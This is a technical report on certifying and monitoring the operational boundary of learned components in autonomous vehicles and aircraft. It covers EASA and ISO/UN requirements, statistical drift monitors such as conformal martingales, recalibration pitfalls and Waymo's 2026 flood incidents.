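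EASA asks applicants to design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. The system should also monitor whether its outputs meet the expected performance and whether its confidence is high enough, and the results should be recorded.

EASA also defines a "novelty" as an input that lies inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the developers had included another parameter. The flooded street is a novelty for an ODD that omits water depth. A monitor that checks only the listed parameters will accept it. EASA's remedy is to analyse the case afterwards and revise the ODD.

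Applicants must also show that the ODD is complete. Stefani (2026) describes this as proving that developers have verified the system in all relevant conditions, and points to a gap between listing those conditions and showing that tests cover them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that EASA does not specify tools or processes for this, and proposes a set of them. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Escorihuela, 2023) starts from categories of data that a component may encounter, rather than from the driving scenarios common in road transport.

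The closest thing to a numerical requirement is an objective on generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. But EASA defines generalisation as performance on unseen data from the *same* distribution as the training data, so such a bound does not cover missed refusals outside that distribution.

EASA instead limits where learned components may be used. In aviation, each component has a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Issue 02 initially rules out levels A and B for supervised learning and allows only level D for unsupervised learning. A gate fitted to unlabelled records of acceptable situations would probably count as unsupervised, in which case it could not be the component that prevents a crash, however well it scored in tests. EASA also does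 not allow a lower level for items within a learned component, so developers cannot get around the limit by combining two lower-level items inside it.

Issue 02 covers only systems that assist people or work under their oversight. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June. It adds reinforcement learning, a common way to train planners, and systems that operate without a person present. The comment period ended on 12 August.

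EASA is developing formal rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Those requirements call for appropriate accuracy and robustness but set no error rate for refusals. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference still described both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals, and did not list a second NPA among the agency's recent work.

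The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing ED-324 with the American body SAE, which calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. A draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a new title that refers to machine learning instead of AI. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. ED-324 concerns the development process and the evidence for approval, so even the published version is unlikely to set a permitted rate of missed refusals.

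### What road certifiers ask

Road transport has more finished documents. Four of them are voluntary standards:

- ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common structure for writing an ODD, with categories for the road, the weather and other traffic.
- ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a sensor works as designed but cannot see through spray. Developers look for the conditions that cause such hazards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.
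- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this kind of analysis to AI components in road vehicles, including their training data.
- UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address.

The EU regulation on driverless vehicles is law, and the UN rules approved in June 2026 are intended to become law. The EU regulation requires a vehicle to recognise the limits of its ODD and to respond when a condition no longer holds. UN guidelines from 2024, which were a step towards the new UN rules, call for the same ability.

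| Document | Defined domain | Detection of leaving it | Maximum rate of missed refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Yes, for each learned component | Yes | No |
| ISO 34503 | Yes, with a format | Outside its scope | No |
| ISO 21448 | Yes | One possible safety measure | No, developers set overall criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, including the AI component's inputs | One possible safety measure | No |
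| UL 4600 | Yes | Yes, in the safety case | No |
| EU regulation | Yes | Yes | No, only an indicative target for the whole system |
| UN rules | Yes | Yes | No |

Khlaaf gives one reason to be wary of failure rates for software. Hardware parts wear out at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail. Software fails systematically, so a gate that accepts a given flood will accept it every time. A failure rate can still be meaningful because the floods a vehicle meets vary, but it holds only for the mix of floods and the version of the gate used to measure it.

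A manufacturer can derive a limit on missed refusals from a target for the whole vehicle. The EU regulation mentions $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. Suppose the manufacturer allots a tenth of that to missed floods. If a vehicle meets a flooded street once in 10,000 hours and one entry into water in 100 kills someone, the false acceptance rate for floods can be at most

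$$\beta \le \frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-4} \times 10^{-2}} = 1\%$$

This is within reach of the test with 459 staged floods described earlier, if those floods resemble real ones.

The limit on needless stops may be harder to meet. If needless stops are also allotted a tenth of the total, and one in a million kills someone, the vehicle can make at most one per 100 hours. A monitor that raises a false alarm every two minutes, like the one Xiong and colleagues tested on recorded driving, would cause 3,000 times that many if the vehicle stopped at every alarm.

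The manufacturer cannot do the same calculation for a hazard that nobody has listed, because it has no frequency to put into the formula and no examples to test.

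## How is the boundary monitored and changed after deployment?

After deployment, a company can count refusals and measure how unfamiliar its vehicles' surroundings look, but it can rarely count the hazards the refusal mechanism missed. Statistical tests can detect changes in conditions while limiting false alarms. When engineers change the boundary, part of the old certificate lapses, and which part depends on what they changed. Waymo's trouble with flooded streets in 2026 shows how hard it is to avoid missed refusals without leaving vehicles stopped in traffic.

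In this section, "out-of-domain" means outside the current version of the operational design domain (ODD). Suppose the delivery vehicle's ODD now excludes flooded streets.

### What a company can count

A company can easily record how often the gate refuses, the distribution of its familiarity scores, and what happens after it accepts, such as hard braking, a call for remote help or a crash. False acceptances that end without incident are harder to record, because if the vehicle drives through a flood and comes out undamaged, the log may look like that of any other journey.

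The refusal rate is a weak indicator of missed hazards. In the earlier example of 10,000 streets with 20 floods, the gate refuses about 100 dry streets and 15 floods. If it stopped refusing floods, the total would fall from about 115 to about 100, but chance typically moves the total by about 10 anyway.

Reviewing a random sample of accepted streets is not much better. Only 5 of the nearly 9,900 accepted streets were flooded, so a sample of 500 has a 22% chance of including at least one. Reviewers will find more if they pick streets where weather radar showed heavy rain, but they must correct for that selection when they calculate a rate. The company could also fit some vehicles with a water sensor that only records data.

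### Betting that conditions have changed

Suppose the company tests every week whether the familiarity scores have dropped, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Over a year of independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 41%. A conformal test martingale allows checks at any time without this problem. According to *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), Vovk and colleagues introduced the method in 2003. It works like a betting game:

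1. For each new street, compute a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far (including the new one) that are at least as unfamiliar. If the streets are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, by the same argument about ranks as in conformal calibration.
2. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that p-values will be low. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a simple bet that multiplies the money by $1.5 - p$.
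3. Raise the alarm if the money ever reaches 100.

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair and the bettor's expected money stays at 1. If the bettor had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100 and stopped there, the expected money would be above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. In general, the chance of reaching a threshold $c$ is at most $1/c$, a result called Ville's inequality.

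Fourteen streets in a row with a p-value of 0.1 would raise the alarm, because $1.4^{14}$ is about 111. If a wet season pushed all p-values between 0 and 0.5, the alarm would typically take about 21 streets.

But while nothing changes, this bettor typically loses about 4% of its remaining money per street. After 100 ordinary streets, only about 1% is left, and the alarm then takes about twice as long to go off. Prinster and colleagues therefore spread the money over several strategies, one of which is not to bet.

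In tests on three data sets where the relation between inputs and right answers suddenly changed, the method raised an alarm after 115 to 192 new cases on average. A method that tracks errors directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 475 to 813. The first method's bets used scores calculated from the right answers. A martingale on familiarity scores needs no answers, but it can detect only a change in the inputs.

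Such an alarm applies to the whole stream of streets rather than to any single street. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) makes the same distinction. A slightly wetter season might trigger the alarm even if the gate is right to accept every street.

WATCH is designed to ignore harmless changes. When an inputs-only martingale indicates that the inputs have changed, WATCH reweights the old cases to resemble the new ones, and it raises the main alarm only if the new cases still look wrong. In a test with photographs, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm when fewer than half of them were slightly brightened, but WATCH did not. When 70% were strongly brightened, WATCH raised the alarm too.

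The general theory of reweighting requires the assumption that the next case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Early versions of the *WATCH* paper omitted this assumption. Weather violates it, because the last hour's rain predicts the weather on the next street better than last month's rain does.

### When the alarm never stops

The limit on false alarms depends on exchangeability, which real data streams often lack. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a conformal martingale to monitor a system that corrects forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. With a 5% limit, at most about 7 of their 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did, each between 18 and 1,340 times. On artificial exchangeable scores, the same software raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

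The whole system raised false alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. It kept learning during the runs, which made its scores non-exchangeable. A gate that updates itself while a martingale monitors its scores could have the same problem.

The most damage came from the system's response to each alarm, which was to adapt faster and partly reset itself. During one disturbance in the weather data, this response made one forecasting model's error about 12 times as large as without the monitor. An alarm should therefore prompt an investigation before anyone changes the boundary.

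If the delivery vehicle computed a score every second, 14 seconds on one mildly unusual street could set off the alarm. Scoring each journey once makes the scores less dependent on each other, although journeys on the same wet day still resemble each other. Han and Qu recommend reporting how often a monitor fires on clean data. To measure this, the company could replay data from an ordinary season and count the alarms before relying on the monitor.

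### Tracking mistakes when the answers come late

A change in the weather matters only if it causes the vehicle to make more mistakes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes tests that raise an alarm only when the error rate rises too far. They work even if the right answers arrive late or in batches.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, explain the calculation. Let $R_t$ be the error rate in week $t$, and let $R_0$ be the rate before deployment. The monitor tracks the average so far:

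$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i$$

The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on $\bar R_t$ exceeds an upper bound on $R_0$ plus a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so checking every week does not increase the false alarm rate.

Averaging over the whole period makes the test slow to detect a late fault. Suppose the error rate is 1% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 5%, and the tolerance is one percentage point. Even if the company knew the weekly rates exactly, the average would not exceed 2% until the 14th week after the jump.

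This problem is worse for rare hazards. If the gate stopped refusing floods, the share of accepted streets that are flooded would rise only from about 0.05% to 0.2%. Reviewers checking 200 random accepted streets a week would need nearly a year to get through 10,000, and would expect to find about 20 flooded streets instead of 5.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by adding an automatic labeller. Suppose it marks 3% of a large set of unreviewed streets as mistakes. On 200 streets that people have also reviewed, it marks 3.5% and the people mark 5%. The labeller therefore seems to miss 1.5 percentage points, and adding these to the 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%. This estimate is right on average however bad the labeller is, but a bad labeller saves little work.

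The reviewed streets must be a random sample. Crash reports may arrive within hours and routine reviews after weeks, so the company should wait until it has reviewed a week's whole sample before adding that week to the average. Otherwise the early results, which will be mostly bad, would skew the average.

### Tests without any answers

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model's estimates of the first model's errors in place of the correct answers. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods need hard-to-check assumptions about the models' calibration to limit false alarms.

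*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) adapts Rejectron's rival rules into a test called the Detectron. It trains rivals that agree with the deployed classifier on the training data but disagree with it as often as possible on new recordings. The training objective gives one extra agreement on the training data more weight than disagreement on every new recording. For comparison, the Detectron then trains other rivals to disagree with the classifier on data of the familiar kind that it has not seen. If disagreement is much easier on the new recordings, the training data do not determine the right answers for them.

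The test can work with as few as ten new examples, but its theorem shows only that the inputs have changed, not that the classifier is making more mistakes. Like Rejectron, it assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same. If the brakes wear out, a street that looks the same as before can become dangerous, and no test on unlabelled images can detect that.

### Keeping only the long-run average

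Han and Qu mention adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, as a way to track calibration when conditions change. Instead of testing for a change, it keeps adjusting the threshold. For a gate with a target false refusal rate of $\varepsilon$, the rule would be

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - r_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the false refusal budget used to set the threshold for acceptable street $t$, $r_t$ is 1 if the gate refused that street and 0 if it accepted it, and $\gamma$ is the step size. Each false refusal lowers the budget a lot, and each correct acceptance raises it a little.

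The budget can never fall below $-\gamma$, because the gate refuses nothing once the budget is zero or negative. Adding up the steps then shows that the false refusal rate over $T$ acceptable streets is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{a_1 + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This bound does not require exchangeability. It is 1.012% for a target of 1%, a starting budget of 1%, a step size of 0.05 and 10,000 streets.

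But the bound covers only the average over the whole run, so the gate can still behave badly at particular times. In this example, one false refusal lowers the budget from 1% to about −4%. With 999 calibration streets, the gate then refuses nothing, not even a flood, until it has accepted another 81 acceptable streets.

The rule also requires engineers to determine whether each refused street was acceptable. If they skip that step and steer the overall refusal rate towards 1%, the rule will loosen the gate in a storm, because a storm causes many correct refusals. A threshold calibrated on hazards can limit how far the rule loosens the gate, but the bound on false refusals then no longer holds.

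### Widening the boundary

Engineers usually want to widen a boundary because it refuses too much. They can start by having people review a random sample of refused streets against the written standard. But the vehicle stopped, so nobody saw what the planner would have done. That evidence has to come from simulation, staged tests or people driving the same streets.

A successful outcome is weak evidence that a situation was acceptable. If crossing 30 cm of water damages the vehicle 5% of the time, ten crossings in a row will cause no damage about 60% of the time. Showing that the damage rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence, takes 299 independent crossings without damage.

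If engineers add every uneventful water crossing to the acceptable records, the boundary expands to include them. The gate then accepts more deep-water crossings, most of which also end well and become new records. It is safer to add a case only if it had a measured margin, such as spare stopping distance or water well below the vehicle's air intake.

### Trying out and recalibrating a new gate

A new gate can first run in parallel with the old one, on the same inputs, while only the old gate controls the vehicle. Suppose the gates disagree on 600 of 100,000 streets, including 500 that the new gate accepts and the old one refused. Reviewers can concentrate on those 500. If the streets are independent and none turns out to be a hazard, the hazard rate among newly accepted streets is at most about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

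This comparison does not reveal hazards that both gates accept. It also leaves out situations the vehicle never reached because the old gate stopped it. After the parallel trial, the company could put the new gate in control of a few vehicles on easy routes.

The new threshold then needs fresh calibration cases from the new conditions, including acceptable streets that the gate refused. Suppose the company allows the gate to refuse 1% of acceptable streets and recalibrates every week using only streets that the gate accepted. Each recalibration would remove the least familiar 1% of the streets that were left. After a year, the gate would refuse about 41% of acceptable streets, although every weekly calibration appeared to meet the 1% limit.

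Levy and Perl propose that a repeat test against the same failure rate and inputs should either confirm or defeat a certificate. For a gate, the need for a new test depends on the change:

| Change | Limit on false refusals | Limit on accepting known hazards | Proof that the gate refuses a stated range of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Lapses | Holds | Holds |
| More lenient threshold | Holds | Lapses | Needs rechecking |
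| Retrained encoder or score | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| New town, season or sensor | Lapses | Lapses | Holds, but may cover the wrong inputs |
| Retrained planner, new brakes or new fallback | Holds if the labels are still right | Holds if the labels are still right | Holds |

In the last row, the labels may be out of date, as in the earlier example of the worn brakes. If engineers labelled a street acceptable because the old planner handled it, they have to check that the new planner does too.

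### Waymo's flooded streets

In April 2026, floodwater stranded an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). On 20 April, a second empty car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected the water and slowed down but drove on. The flood swept it into a creek, but nobody was hurt.

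Waymo tightened its limits the same day. Its recall report, which NHTSA published, says the company used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The company estimated that all of them had the defect, meaning they might slow down but not stop for impassable water on higher-speed roads.

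The new limits were only an interim remedy. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still missing, and required an amended report.

Public documents do not show whether a learned gate was involved, and the cause field in the recall report is blank. A learned model may have underestimated the depth, or a hand-written rule may have allowed the car to proceed slowly.

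Both kinds of error occurred the next month. In early May, a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers got through in the next lane, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. On 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and stayed there for about an hour. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts as one of its signals, and that the streets had flooded before the service issued any.

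Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, and then in Texas because severe weather was forecast (Associated Press, *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*, 2026). The pauses eventually reached six cities (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026).

On 18 November, a storm brought record rain to San Francisco. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, then suspended service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 a.m. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), the mayor said at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded intersection, and remote operators took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane. Another car stood in a flooded crosswalk while traffic drove around it, according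 to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

Waymo stopped earlier for the next storm. It paused Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of the forecast (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

**Missed refusals.** The San Antonio car detected the water but responded too mildly, so better detection alone might not have helped. One such accident was enough to justify a recall without waiting for a statistical alarm. But it is not enough to estimate the miss rate, because the recall report does not give the number of floods the cars had met and avoided. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week. If one trip in 10,000 met a flooded street, the fleet would meet about 50 floods a week. If it wrongly accepted 1% of them, a car would drive into a flood about every two weeks.

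**Fleet-wide limits.** A company can apply a weather limit to every car within hours, without retraining. The limit works even when a car would misjudge the water. But it also keeps cars off many dry streets, and it depends on a timely warning, which did not come in Atlanta. The company loses rides if it pauses service before a storm, but if it waits until the storm has started, every car on the road needs a safe place to go.

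**Stops that block traffic.** Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the San Francisco cars refused to continue or the water had disabled them. Either way, a storm affects many cars at once. If 300 cars stop within a few minutes and ten remote operators need five minutes for each, the last car waits about two and a half hours.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had caused a similar problem, with cars stopping at intersections. Waymo's procedure for confirming what to do had worked in smaller power cuts, but in a post reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), the company said it was changing the procedure to match the size of its fleet. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, cites these stops in intersections and traffic lanes to argue that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard.

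The other drivers' success in Austin shows only that the next lane was passable at that moment, so the car's refusal may have been correct even though it looks false. Before a company widens the boundary by adding that street to its acceptable records, its engineers would need to know how deep the water was in the car's own lane and how much more the car could have handled.
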